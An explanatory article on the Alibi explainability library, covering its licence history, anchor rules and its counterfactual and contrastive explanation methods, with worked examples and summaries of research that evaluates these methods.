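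Outside production, the main restriction is the kind of model. Integrated gradients works only with models built in TensorFlow or its Keras interface, and three of the four counterfactual and contrastive methods need TensorFlow to run. In 2021 Klaise and colleagues hoped to offer the same features for PyTorch, the main alternative, in the near future. Similarity explanations and the reinforcement-learning counterfactuals support both frameworks, but integrated gradients never gained PyTorch support. The anchor, counterfactual and contrastive methods also assume classification, so someone with a model that predicts house prices can use only the attribution, similarity and global methods.

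### Licence and releases

Alibi grew quickly for about four years:

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.0 and 0.2.0 | May 2019 | Anchors, contrastive explanations, counterfactuals, trust scores |
| 0.3.0 | September 2019 | Linearity measure |
| 0.4.0 | March 2020 | Kernel SHAP, results split into `meta` and `data` |
| 0.5.0 | June 2020 | Tree SHAP, accumulated local effects, integrated gradients |
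| 0.6.1 | September 2021 | Counterfactuals by reinforcement learning |
| 0.7.0 | May 2022 | Similarity explanations, ProtoSelect |
| 0.8.0 | September 2022 | Partial dependence |
| 0.9.0 | January 2023 | Permutation importance, partial dependence variance |

On 22 January 2024, Seldon moved Alibi from the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, to the Business Source License. The company said the old licence no longer reflected the software's value and that it wanted to reduce the threat of others benefiting from its work. Anyone can still read and modify the code, and use it for free in development and testing. Using it on a model in production requires a paid subscription, except for non-profit educational institutions.

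According to Seldon's *Licensing FAQs*, the new terms apply from version 0.9.5 onwards, and each version changes to Apache 2.0 four years after its release. A bank that wants to explain live loan decisions without paying can use version 0.9.4, released in July 2023, or wait until 2028 for later versions.

Alibi's latest release on PyPI in late November 2026 was still version 0.9.6, a minor maintenance release from April 2024. piwheels also lists a development version, 0.9.7.dev0, but it dates from the same day as 0.9.6. The code repository was not archived as of September 2025, when Ecosyste.ms recorded 155 open issues and a change on the 4th. Seldon still markets the library as part of its commercial products, but the latest Python version listed as supported in the change log is 3.11, added in June 2023. New users should check that Alibi works with their versions of Python, TensorFlow and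 SHAP before building on it.

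## How does an anchor rule explain a prediction?

An anchor is a rule that gives conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model calls it positive". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed these rules in *Anchors* (2018) to fix a weakness in LIME, their earlier method. When LIME explained why a model judged "This movie is not bad" to be positive, the word "not" counted towards the positive verdict. Someone who assumed that "not" also counted as positive in a review containing "not good" would get the model's prediction wrong. An anchor's conditions specify exactly which inputs it applies to, which LIME's weights don't.

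### Precision and coverage

Let $x$ be the input to explain, $f$ the model and $A$ a rule, with $A(z) = 1$ if an input $z$ meets all the rule's conditions. The method draws perturbations from a distribution $D$, and $D(z \mid A)$ is the same distribution restricted to perturbations that satisfy the rule. The rule's precision and coverage are

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(z) = f(x)}\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr].$$

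A rule's precision is the share of perturbations satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as $x$. A rule is an anchor for $x$ if $x$ satisfies it and its precision is at least a threshold $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. A rule's coverage is the share of all perturbations that satisfy it.

Nobody can calculate the precision exactly for an arbitrary black-box model, so the method estimates it from samples and requires only that

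$$P\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A) \ge \tau\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the method should return a rule that falls short of the threshold at most one time in twenty. If several rules qualify, it picks the one with the widest coverage. Otherwise it could always return a rule that lists every feature of the input, which would be precise but useless for other inputs.

Anchors need classes, so suppose the model calls a sickness score of 3 or more "ill". The patient with fever and cough scores 2 and is "not ill". If each symptom appears independently in half the perturbations, the possible rules are:

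| Rule | Scores of the perturbations it covers | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0, 5, 5, 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fever | 5, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cough | 5, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fever and cough | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

Only the last rule reaches 0.95, so the anchor is "fever and cough". That rule includes the patient's whole record, but it shows that neither symptom is enough by itself, which the SHAP values of +1 and +1 did not show. It doesn't show what the model predicts for people outside the rule, such as a person with no symptoms, who is also "not ill".

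The anchor changes if the symptoms are rarer or more common in the perturbations:

| Perturbations with each symptom | Precision with no conditions | Precision of "fever" | Anchor | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.02 | No conditions | 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Fever and cough | 0.25 |
| 96% | 0.92 | 0.96 | Fever, or cough | 0.96 |

In the first row, the model classifies almost everyone as "not ill", so the empty rule qualifies as an anchor. This makes the patient's symptoms seem irrelevant, although the model classifies 98% of people with a fever as "ill".

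### Searching for the rule

As with the subsets in SHAP, there are too many possible rules to try one by one. The search therefore starts with the empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Each round has to identify the condition that gives the highest precision without running the model too often.

Ribeiro and colleagues treat the search for a rule as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler wants to find the best of several slot machines with as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine. A pull draws a perturbed input that satisfies the rule and runs the model on it. The reward is 1 if the prediction is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

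An algorithm called KL-LUCB decides which candidate rules to sample. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's precision. At each step it samples from the candidate with the highest average precision so far and from the other candidate with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For example, if three rules have preserved the prediction in 90, 88 and 60 of their first 100 samples, KL-LUCB next samples from the first two. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the chosen rule's precision is within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's. The search then tests the chosen rule against the threshold $\tau$, drawing more samples until both of the rule's bounds lie on the same side of $\tau$.

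A greedy search keeps only one rule per round, so it can't undo a bad choice. Neither fever nor cough raises the precision by itself, so in a longer record a greedy search might pass over both and choose a condition that helps slightly. *Anchors* therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates in each round and at the end returns the qualifying rule with the widest coverage. Adding conditions can't widen a rule's coverage, so the search also drops any candidate whose coverage is already below that of the best anchor found. A forerunner, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looked for the shortest precise rule instead of the one with the widest coverage.

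Alibi's search function keeps only one candidate by default, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base*. Users who want the search described in the paper have to raise `beam_size` to 10, which requires more model runs.

Ribeiro and colleagues generated their explanations in a few seconds to a few minutes. The time now varies widely with the model. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) measured an average of 0.18 seconds for boosted trees that predict income, but 513 seconds for the language model Llama 3 8B when it classified the sentiment of short reviews. Their version stores partial rules from earlier explanations and adapts them to new inputs, which cut the average for Llama to 59 seconds. The rules lengthened from 4.3 to 5.4 words, and their average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu, Liu and Zhang set $\delta$ to 0.6 in these tests, so under their own definition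 a rule had to reach the precision threshold with a probability of only 0.4.

### What replaces the other features

The perturbations keep the features named in the rule and vary the rest. Alibi's *Anchors*, the documentation page for the method, offers somewhat different ways of doing this from the 2018 paper:

| Input | 2018 paper | Alibi |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Takes the rest of the row as a whole from a validation dataset | Divides numerical columns into ranges, keeps the ranges and categories in the rule, and samples the other features from training data |
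| Text | Replaces other words with similar words of the same part of speech | Uses the placeholder "UNK", similar words, or words predicted by a language model |
| Image | Lays another picture over the other superpixels | Uses each superpixel's average value, or another picture |

Like the marginal version of SHAP, the paper's method for tables can create unlikely combinations of fixed and sampled features.

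The image perturbations are much stranger. To explain why the Inception network classified an image as a beagle, Ribeiro and colleagues kept parts of the dog and replaced everything else. The network still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence when the animal was underwater or had a human body. This is a real finding about the network, but it concerns images the network will rarely be given. *GANchors* (2019) proposes filling in the replaced parts with a generative model, so that the samples look more like the training images.

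Short rules can also expose a model's flaws. A system that answered questions about a photograph replied "dog" when asked what animal the photograph showed. The anchor was the single word "What", and the system also answered "dog" when asked what floor the photograph showed. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again, one anchor combined being male, black and unmarried with two facts about the person's crimes. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that it would be unfair to use the model for bail decisions.

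### The 2018 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested anchors on simulated users, who received an explanation of one prediction and used it to predict the model's output for other cases. They used data on income, repeat offending and loans, with three kinds of model for each. A simulated user applied an anchor only where its conditions held, while a naive user of LIME applied the weights to every case. With boosted trees on the income data (known as "adult"), users were right 96.2% of the time with anchors and 81.0% with LIME. Across all nine combinations of data and model, the figures ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% for anchors and from 65.7% to 81.0% for LIME. Two of the anchor figures were below 95%, which is consistent with the guarantee because it covers perturbations rather than new test cases.

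The naive user is a weak comparison. The researchers also simulated a LIME user who predicted only when the weights gave a confident answer, and set the confidence level so that precision matched the anchors'. This user could apply explanations to more cases than the anchor user in five of the nine combinations, and fewer in the other four. The researchers used the test answers to set the confidence level, so a real person couldn't set it as well.

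A typical anchor covers few cases. For boosted trees on the repeat-offending data, each anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average. Ten anchors chosen by submodular pick, the selection procedure from the LIME paper, together covered about half of the cases.

The researchers then recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. At each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new cases, or answered "I don't know". They used LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other. These are the results for the income data:

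| Explanations seen | Cases the students predicted | Correct among those | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 29.8 |
| One from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28.5 |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 13.0 |
| Two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 37.8 |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 10.5 |

After one explanation, students with anchors made no mistakes but left more than half the cases unanswered. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that they got 43% of all cases right, while students with LIME got about 61% right and 28% wrong. Which result is better depends on how serious a mistake would be. After two explanations, both groups got about 8% of all cases wrong and the LIME group got more right, so the only remaining advantage of anchors on this dataset was speed.

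Anchors did better than LIME on the repeat-offending data. The students' precision with LIME fell from 98.1% after one explanation to 72.9% after two, while with anchors it stayed above 95%. In a question-answering task with two photographs, students' accuracy on one of them was 61.5% with no explanation, 57.5% with LIME and 93.0% with an anchor. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

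Ribeiro and colleagues invented both methods, so they presumably knew how to run LIME properly, but they were arguing for its successor. The task also suits anchors, because a person can apply an if-then rule to a new case without arithmetic. The task doesn't test whether users can tell which features influenced a prediction most.

### Long rules and empty rules

An anchor can become very long when a prediction is close to the model's decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man for whom the model gave a probability of only 0.57 of earning more than $50,000. His anchor needed conditions on nine of the twelve features, so it would apply to few other people. The researchers suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases, as long as users remember that its weights may not apply to anyone else.

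Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives unbalanced training data as a second cause of long rules. If 95% of past applicants got their loans, perturbed versions of a refused applicant will mostly resemble approved applicants, so the rule needs many conditions to preserve the refusal. An approved applicant may instead get an empty rule, as in the example where few people had symptoms. For images, an empty anchor appears as a completely black picture.

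Sometimes no rule reaches the required precision. Alibi divides numbers into ranges, so even a rule that includes every feature can cover applicants with different predictions and have a precision below 0.95. In that case Alibi returns the failed rule with the widest coverage, so users should compare the reported precision with the threshold they set.

### Rules that contradict each other

Suppose one anchor links high debt to refusal and another links high income to approval. Both anchors could have a precision of 0.95, as long as few people have both high debt and high income. But anyone who does have both satisfies two rules with opposite predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts possible but unlikely.

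In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) looked for conflicting anchors by repeating the 2018 set-up on the same three datasets with four kinds of model. They generated anchors for all the validation cases and used a logic solver to check whether any input could satisfy two rules with opposite predictions. They found conflicts in all 12 combinations of dataset and model, in between 0.25% and 9.38% of the pairs of rules with different predictions. For boosted trees on the income data, 565 rules produced 3,195 conflicting pairs. The solver checked only that the conditions on each feature were compatible, so some conflicts may involve people who could not exist.

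Siala and colleagues suggest that more accurate models have fewer conflicts, but on their loan data the neural network was the least accurate of the four models and had the smallest share of conflicting pairs.

Ribeiro and colleagues recommend warning the user about a conflict and perhaps raising the precision threshold. *ReasonX* (2026) found that a higher threshold reduced the coverage of anchors. *ReasonX* takes its own rules from a surrogate decision tree. Those rules were longer than anchors but had higher precision and coverage on average, though the method sometimes returned no rule.

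### How much the guarantee promises

A refused applicant may want to know whether other people covered by her anchor would also be refused. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that an anchor with a precision below 1 can't determine this for any particular person if the model might be a decision tree of unlimited depth. For any finite list of other applicants, a deep enough tree can put each person in a tiny leaf of their own and produce any combination of predictions for them without changing the rule's precision.

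An anchor still changes the probability of a prediction. If its precision is 0.95, a person drawn at random from the same distribution who satisfies the rule has a 95% chance of getting the same prediction. Günther and colleagues also prove that anchors rule out some predictions if the tree's depth has a known limit or the precision is exactly 1. But a displayed precision of 1.00 doesn't establish that the true precision is exactly 1, because Alibi estimates precision from a sample.

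Other methods calculate explanations that hold for every possible input. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) compared anchors with two of these methods for linear models and found that anchors were much shorter. On Spambase, a spam-detection dataset, anchors averaged 1.24 features for inputs that the model classified. The paper describes the extra length of the other explanations as a natural consequence of their full guarantee.

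*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) measured how often anchors lack that guarantee. It used exact reasoning to check anchors for boosted trees on five datasets. It found counterexamples, inputs that satisfied the rule but got a different prediction, for 80.5% of the anchors on the income data, 99.4% on the repeat-offending data and 3.0% on the loan data. An anchor fails this test if it has even one counterexample, so a rule that is required to have only 95% precision could easily fail. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that the test is nevertheless fair, because the 2018 paper describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". The formal definition is weaker than that description, and users should rely on the definition.

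*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports a more damaging result, because it allows a rule to have some exceptions. For decision trees, anchors were less precise and less concise than explanations with a proven level of precision. The anchors also often included features that the tree had not tested to reach its prediction. If race appears in an anchor, that is therefore a reason to investigate the model, but it doesn't prove that the model used race for that person.

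Another option is to train the model to explain itself. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) built a network that outputs a set of sufficient features with each prediction. On records from banking and IT support, its explanations were sufficient much more often than anchors and took much less time to compute. A bank would have to retrain its model to use this approach.

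### Anchors for text

The choice of perturbations has a particularly odd effect on repeated words. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, analysed the package that accompanies the 2018 paper. By default, it gives each word outside the rule a one-half probability of being replaced by "UNK", instead of substituting similar words as the paper describes.

Suppose a model calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If each word appears once, the anchor contains both. If "very" appears several times and the rule fixes only "good", the prediction stays positive as long as at least one "very" remains. With four occurrences, the chance of this is $1 - (1/2)^4 = 0.94$, just below the threshold, but with five it is 0.97. The anchor then shrinks to "good", although the model still requires both words. Lopardo and colleagues saw this when they ran the package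 100 times, with some variation between runs.

The results for linear models are more reassuring. With an exhaustive search instead of the package's approximate one, the anchor should contain only words that push towards the prediction. The search adds these words in order of their coefficient multiplied by a measure of how rare each word is in the training documents.

The real package follows this pattern less closely when the model is confident, because many short rules then qualify and the package picks among them more or less at random. Lopardo and colleagues compared its anchors with the words their theory predicted for a logistic model of Yelp reviews, scoring the overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). The average score was 0.35 for all positive predictions, but 0.80 for those with a predicted probability below 0.75. The package can also include words in an anchor that the model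 doesn't use.

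## How do Alibi's counterfactual methods explain a prediction?

All four of Alibi's counterfactual methods search for an altered input that is close to the original and gets a different prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the simplest method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In one of their examples, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000. They wanted explanations that people could act on or use to contest a decision without understanding how the model works internally.

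### Searching for the nearest different outcome

Let $x$ be the original input, $f$ the model and $y'$ the output we want. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term measures how far the new prediction is from the target, and $d$ measures how far the new input is from the original. When the weight $\lambda$ is small, the best solution is to leave the input unchanged. The search therefore solves the problem for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the prediction is close enough to the target.

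For the patient with fever and cough, suppose the target is a score of 5 and the symptoms can take fractional values during the search. If $d$ is the total change in the two symptoms, the best solution keeps one symptom and reduces the other:

| $\lambda$ | Fever | Cough | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.56 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 4.98 |

The search ends with a patient who has only a fever. A patient who has only a cough is equally near and also scores 5, so the result depends on where the search starts. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and suggest that the solutions can serve as a varied set of answers.

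The result also depends on how $d$ compares a change in one feature with a change in another. Wachter and colleagues recommend

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median distance of feature $k$'s values from their own median. A change then costs less in a feature that varies a lot between people. (The rule breaks down if more than half the people share the same value, because the median distance is then zero.) They tested several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade average and admission test score. The table shows what three white students would need for an average predicted grade:

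| Original grades and test score | Nearest by squared distance | Nearest by the recommended distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 and 39.0 | 1.5 and 38.4 | 3.1 and 34.0 |
| 3.7 and 48.0 | −1.6 and 45.9 | 3.7 and 32.4 |
| 2.7 and 18.3 | 8.4 and 20.6 | 2.7 and 34.9 |

Squared distance treats one grade point and one test point as equal changes, which leads to impossible grade averages. For the two black students in the example, the recommended distance gave counterfactuals that changed both their test scores and their race, to white. This shows that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that keeps race the same doesn't show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only one way to change the prediction.

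Wachter and colleagues also expected their distance measure to favor changing few features, much as Lasso keeps few coefficients. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) casts doubt on this. It compared Wachter's method with DiCE, a separate package that generates several counterfactuals at once, and Wachter's method changed more features on all 14 datasets. On a sonar dataset with 60 features, it changed 59.4 on average, while DiCE changed 2.7. This may be because ordinary gradient steps rarely return a feature to exactly its original value.

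### Alibi's version

Seldon's *CF*, the documentation page for this method, puts the weight on the distance instead of the prediction:

$$L=\bigl(f_t(x')-p_t\bigr)^2+\lambda L_1(x',x).$$

Here $f_t$ is the probability of the target class and $p_t$ is the probability the user wants that class to have. A larger $\lambda$ now keeps the counterfactual closer to the original. Alibi first tries a wide range of values, from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-10}$, to find where counterfactuals exist. It then repeatedly halves the remaining range to find the largest $\lambda$ that still gives an acceptable counterfactual.

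By default, the target probability $p_t$ is 1 with a tolerance of 0.05, so Alibi accepts only inputs to which the model gives the new class a probability of at least 95%. If a bank approves loans at 50%, the counterfactual will show a larger change than the applicant needs for approval. Users can lower the target.

Alibi always starts the search at the original input, which can make the search fail. For the patient, both symptoms have the same gradient at that point, so a gradient search would reduce them equally and get stuck when each is about 0.63, with a score of 3.1. Random starting points avoid this problem.

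The method can work with only a prediction function, by changing each feature slightly and measuring how the output changes. But a random forest's output stays flat over small ranges and then jumps, so most small changes have no effect and don't show which way to move the features. In Alibi's terms, it is therefore a black-box method that assumes a differentiable model. According to Klaise and colleagues, neither this method nor the contrastive method supports categorical features in tabular data.

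### What must be present and what must be absent

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, start from how doctors justify a diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. The paper's contrastive explanation method looks for evidence in both present and absent features. A *pertinent positive* is a minimal set of features that would produce the same class by itself. A *pertinent negative* is a minimal set of absent features that would change the class if added.

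To find a pertinent negative, the method looks for an addition $\delta$ to the original input $x_0$ that minimises

$$c\,f_\kappa(x_0,\delta)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, with a floor of $-\kappa$ so that the search doesn't keep lowering it after the class has changed. The next two terms keep the addition small. The last uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network trained to compress inputs and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the altered input is unrealistic. For a pertinent positive, $\delta$ is instead the part of the input to keep, and the first term favors the original class.

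The search starts with $c=0.1$ and multiplies it by ten if no addition changes the class. At each step, it also resets very small changes to exactly zero to avoid many tiny changes.

If the scores 0, 2 and 5 are treated as classes, the patient's pertinent positive is fever and cough together, because either symptom alone would give a score of 5. The patient's anchor was also fever and cough, but a pertinent positive has to preserve the prediction when the other features are absent, rather than when they vary. The patient has no pertinent negative because there is no symptom left to add. A healthy person has two pertinent negatives, fever and cough.

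"Absent" has a clear meaning for a symptom or for a pixel on a black background, but not for an income. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem* lets users set the value that carries no information, and they have to choose it as carefully as the reference for SHAP.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, company invoices and brain scans. Every pertinent positive they found kept the original class, and every pertinent negative changed it. The search accepts only solutions that meet these conditions, so the result shows that the search always found a solution, not that the explanations were good.

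Experts also judged explanations for 45 invoices that a neural network had classified by risk. For one low-risk invoice, the pertinent positive was that the vendor was registered with the company and had a standard business identification number. The pertinent negative was that the vendor wasn't in a high-risk country. The experts accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, compared with 86.6% of LIME's explanations. The gap between the pertinent positives and LIME is about two of the 45 invoices. An expert could also accept a sensible explanation even if the network had used something else.

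### Pulling towards typical cases

*Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) points out that a counterfactual can look realistic overall and still be unusual for its new class. Suppose a model values a house at just under £500,000. Adding bedrooms without adding floor space might raise the prediction above £500,000, but the result wouldn't look like other houses in that price range. The autoencoder term may not prevent this, because it checks whether the input resembles the data as a whole.

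Van Looveren and Klaise therefore add a term that pulls the counterfactual towards a *prototype*, a typical member of another class:

$$L=c\,L_{\text{pred}}+\beta L_1+L_2+L_{\text{AE}}+\theta\,\|\mathrm{ENC}(x_0+\delta)-\mathrm{proto}_j\|_2^2.$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ and the next three terms are the same as in the contrastive method, and the autoencoder term is optional. $\mathrm{ENC}$ is the half of the autoencoder that compresses an input into a short list of numbers. For each class, the method averages the compressed versions of the $K$ members closest to the original input. It uses the nearest average from another class as the prototype. Without an autoencoder, it uses a training example from the other class.

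An average can misrepresent a class that contains different kinds of members. People who score 5 in the sickness model have either a fever or a cough. If the encoder left the symptoms unchanged and both groups were the same size, their average would have half of each symptom, and the model would score it 3. According to Seldon's *CFProto*, Alibi averages all members of the class unless the user sets a smaller number.

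The prototype also helps when the user can only query the model. Estimating the gradient of $L_{\text{pred}}$ takes two model runs per feature, or 1,568 per step for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. A search guided by a prototype can drop that term and run the model once per step to check whether the class has changed. Seldon reports that this made the search about 100 times faster in its example with handwritten digits.

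Van Looveren and Klaise compared versions of the loss on handwritten digits, with 1,500 counterfactuals for each. This experiment had access to the network's gradients, so dropping the prediction term saved less time:

| Loss | Seconds | Steps | Realism ratio (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and distance | 13.1 | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| With autoencoder | 8.4 | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| With prototype | 3.1 | 835 | 1.16 |
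| With both | 2.3 | 497 | 1.21 |
| With prototype, without the prediction term | 1.9 | 777 | 1.10 |

The realism ratio divides the counterfactual's reconstruction error under an autoencoder trained on the new class by its error under one trained on the original class. A value below 1 means the counterfactual looks more like its new class. The prototype clearly helped, but even the best average was above 1, so the altered digits still tended to resemble the originals slightly more. On breast-cancer data, the prototype reduced the ratio from 2.07 to 0.94 and the time from 2.7 to 0.35 seconds.

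The prototype versions changed the inputs more than the loss with only prediction and distance terms, which changed them least in both experiments. The extra changes are sometimes sensible, though. In the cancer data, each measurement has a mean and a worst value, and the prototype versions more often changed related values together.

This method also handles categorical features. It estimates how similar each pair of categories is, either from the model's predictions or from the other columns, and uses these estimates to place the categories along a line. A small change in education can then lead to the next qualification instead of an arbitrary one.

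### Training a generator

The methods above run a new search for every applicant. Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a neural network that produces counterfactuals directly. Training repeats these steps:

1. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, compresses an input.
2. A network called the *actor* receives the compressed input, the model's prediction, a randomly chosen target and a list of permitted changes. It outputs a new compressed input.
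3. The autoencoder expands this into a full input, and the software forces any forbidden values back into the permitted range.
4. The model makes a prediction for the new input. For a classifier, the reward is 1 if it matches the target and 0 otherwise.
5. A second network, the *critic*, learns to predict the reward, and the actor learns to produce outputs that the critic rates highly.

The critic is what makes this work for random forests and other models without useful gradients, because the actor can follow the critic's gradient. The actor minimises

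$$-Q+\lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}}+\lambda_c L_{\text{consist}}.$$

$Q$ is the reward the critic predicts. The sparsity term penalises changes to the original input. The consistency term compresses the finished counterfactual again and penalises any difference between the result and the actor's output, which encourages realistic inputs.

Samoilescu and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with batches of 128, so the model has to score roughly 13 million altered inputs before the method produces its first explanation. This much training makes sense for a bank that has thousands of refusals to explain, but not for someone who needs to explain only one.

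They tested the method on five datasets with five kinds of classifier each. *Validity* is the share of counterfactuals that get the intended prediction. These are the results for the income data:

| Method | Validity | Change in categories | Change in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator | 98.6% | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Nearest suitable person in the training data | 91.0% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| DiCE, random search | 99.9% | 0.05 | 1.76 |

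On the other four datasets, the generator's validity ranged from 86.8% to 99.2%, while looking up the nearest suitable training example always worked. The generator's advantage over the lookup was that it made smaller changes. Once trained, it produced all its answers within a few seconds, whereas the competing methods were allowed up to ten seconds for each case.

### Many answers for one person

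The patient has two equally near counterfactuals, and a real loan applicant may have dozens. Showing only one can make it seem like the only way to get the loan. Wachter and colleagues argue that several counterfactuals are often more useful than the single nearest one, and that the choice should depend on what the person can change. For example, someone who can't raise her income may be able to pay off a debt.

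Samoilescu and colleagues get several counterfactuals from their generator by randomly varying the permitted changes. This lowered validity by 0.5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the dataset. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets and found that more varied counterfactuals tended to be less plausible. Strong relationships between features leave fewer realistic ways to change them.

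When a method offers several counterfactuals, someone still has to choose which ones to show. If the bank chooses, it can leave out embarrassing ones, such as one that changes only the applicant's race.

### Changes that people cannot make

One of Samoilescu and colleagues' varied counterfactuals changes a man's education from a master's degree to school dropout. This change is impossible in real life, but the model accepts the input. The user can prevent such counterfactuals by specifying which features must stay fixed and which may only increase. The trained generator has built-in support for these rules, and the prototype method can hold chosen features at their original values.

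Rules for individual features don't capture how one change leads to another. In another example, the model would predict that a 40-year-old salesman with a high-school education earns over $50,000 if he had a master's degree and a white-collar job. The counterfactual leaves him at 40, although the degree would take years and the rules allowed his age to rise to 45. Similarly, separate rules for debt and savings don't capture that an applicant who pays off a debt from her savings uses up those savings.

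Wachter and colleagues accept that their method ignores such connections, but argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to the public, and that counterfactuals are useful without them. For example, an applicant who learns that a different income would have led to approval can check whether the bank recorded her income correctly. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to contest a decision, but a weaker defence of using them as advice. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (2021) presents a method that accounts for causal relationships and reuses the prototype term to speed up the search.

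*FCx* (2026) compared methods on four datasets and scored how feasible their suggestions were. Its own methods scored highest on almost all the datasets. The contrastive method changed the fewest features on all four, but only 85% and 55% of its answers were valid on two of them, compared with perfect results in 2018. A short list of changes is easy to read, but the changes may not be achievable or produce the intended outcome.

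### Answers that expire

A bank may tell an applicant to reduce her debt to 30% of her income, then retrain its model before she has done so. The nearest counterfactual lies close to the model's decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary can make it invalid. Alibi's default target probability of 95% leaves a margin but requires a larger change.

The same problem arises without retraining if several models fit the data equally well and the bank could have chosen any of them. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) proposes searching for counterfactuals that work across such models. In one of its simulations, the new method succeeded at a rate of 0.96, compared with 0.64 for Wachter's method and 0.63 for DiCE, which both relied on the single best-fitting model. In another, the new method and Wachter's method both had a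 rate of 1. The risk therefore varies from case to case, and a user can check for it by testing a counterfactual on several retrained models.

*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) aims for a mathematical guarantee that a counterfactual will stay valid when the model changes. Alibi's four methods offer no such guarantee. The trained generator may also need retraining, because it learned from the old model's predictions.

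### How the methods compare now

Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, ran 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets, using the same models and measures. These included Wachter's method, the contrastive method and the prototype method, but not the trained generator. No method was best overall. Wachter's took under a second and stayed close to the original inputs, but its counterfactuals could fall in regions with little real data. The prototype method changed few features but was the slowest, averaging 474 seconds. Furman and colleagues call it impractical for large-scale use.

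The prototype term can speed up the search and still leave it slow compared with other implementations, so this result need not contradict the speed gains of 2019. Van Looveren and Klaise changed only the loss and kept the rest of the search the same, while Furman and colleagues compared complete implementations.

Trained generators involve a similar compromise. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) uses one for data such as sensor readings. Its counterfactuals were more realistic than those of several competing methods, but some of those methods, including Wachter's, produced ones closer to the original.

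*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that there are no clear guidelines for judging counterfactuals beyond checking validity, and that papers introducing a new method generally show it winning on their own choice of measures. It also describes choosing among counterfactuals from several methods, which gave results competitive with the best single method. For the refused applicant, this would mean running more than one method, discarding counterfactuals that don't change the prediction or that she couldn't carry out, and showing her a few of the rest.

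## Why can the same prediction get different explanations?

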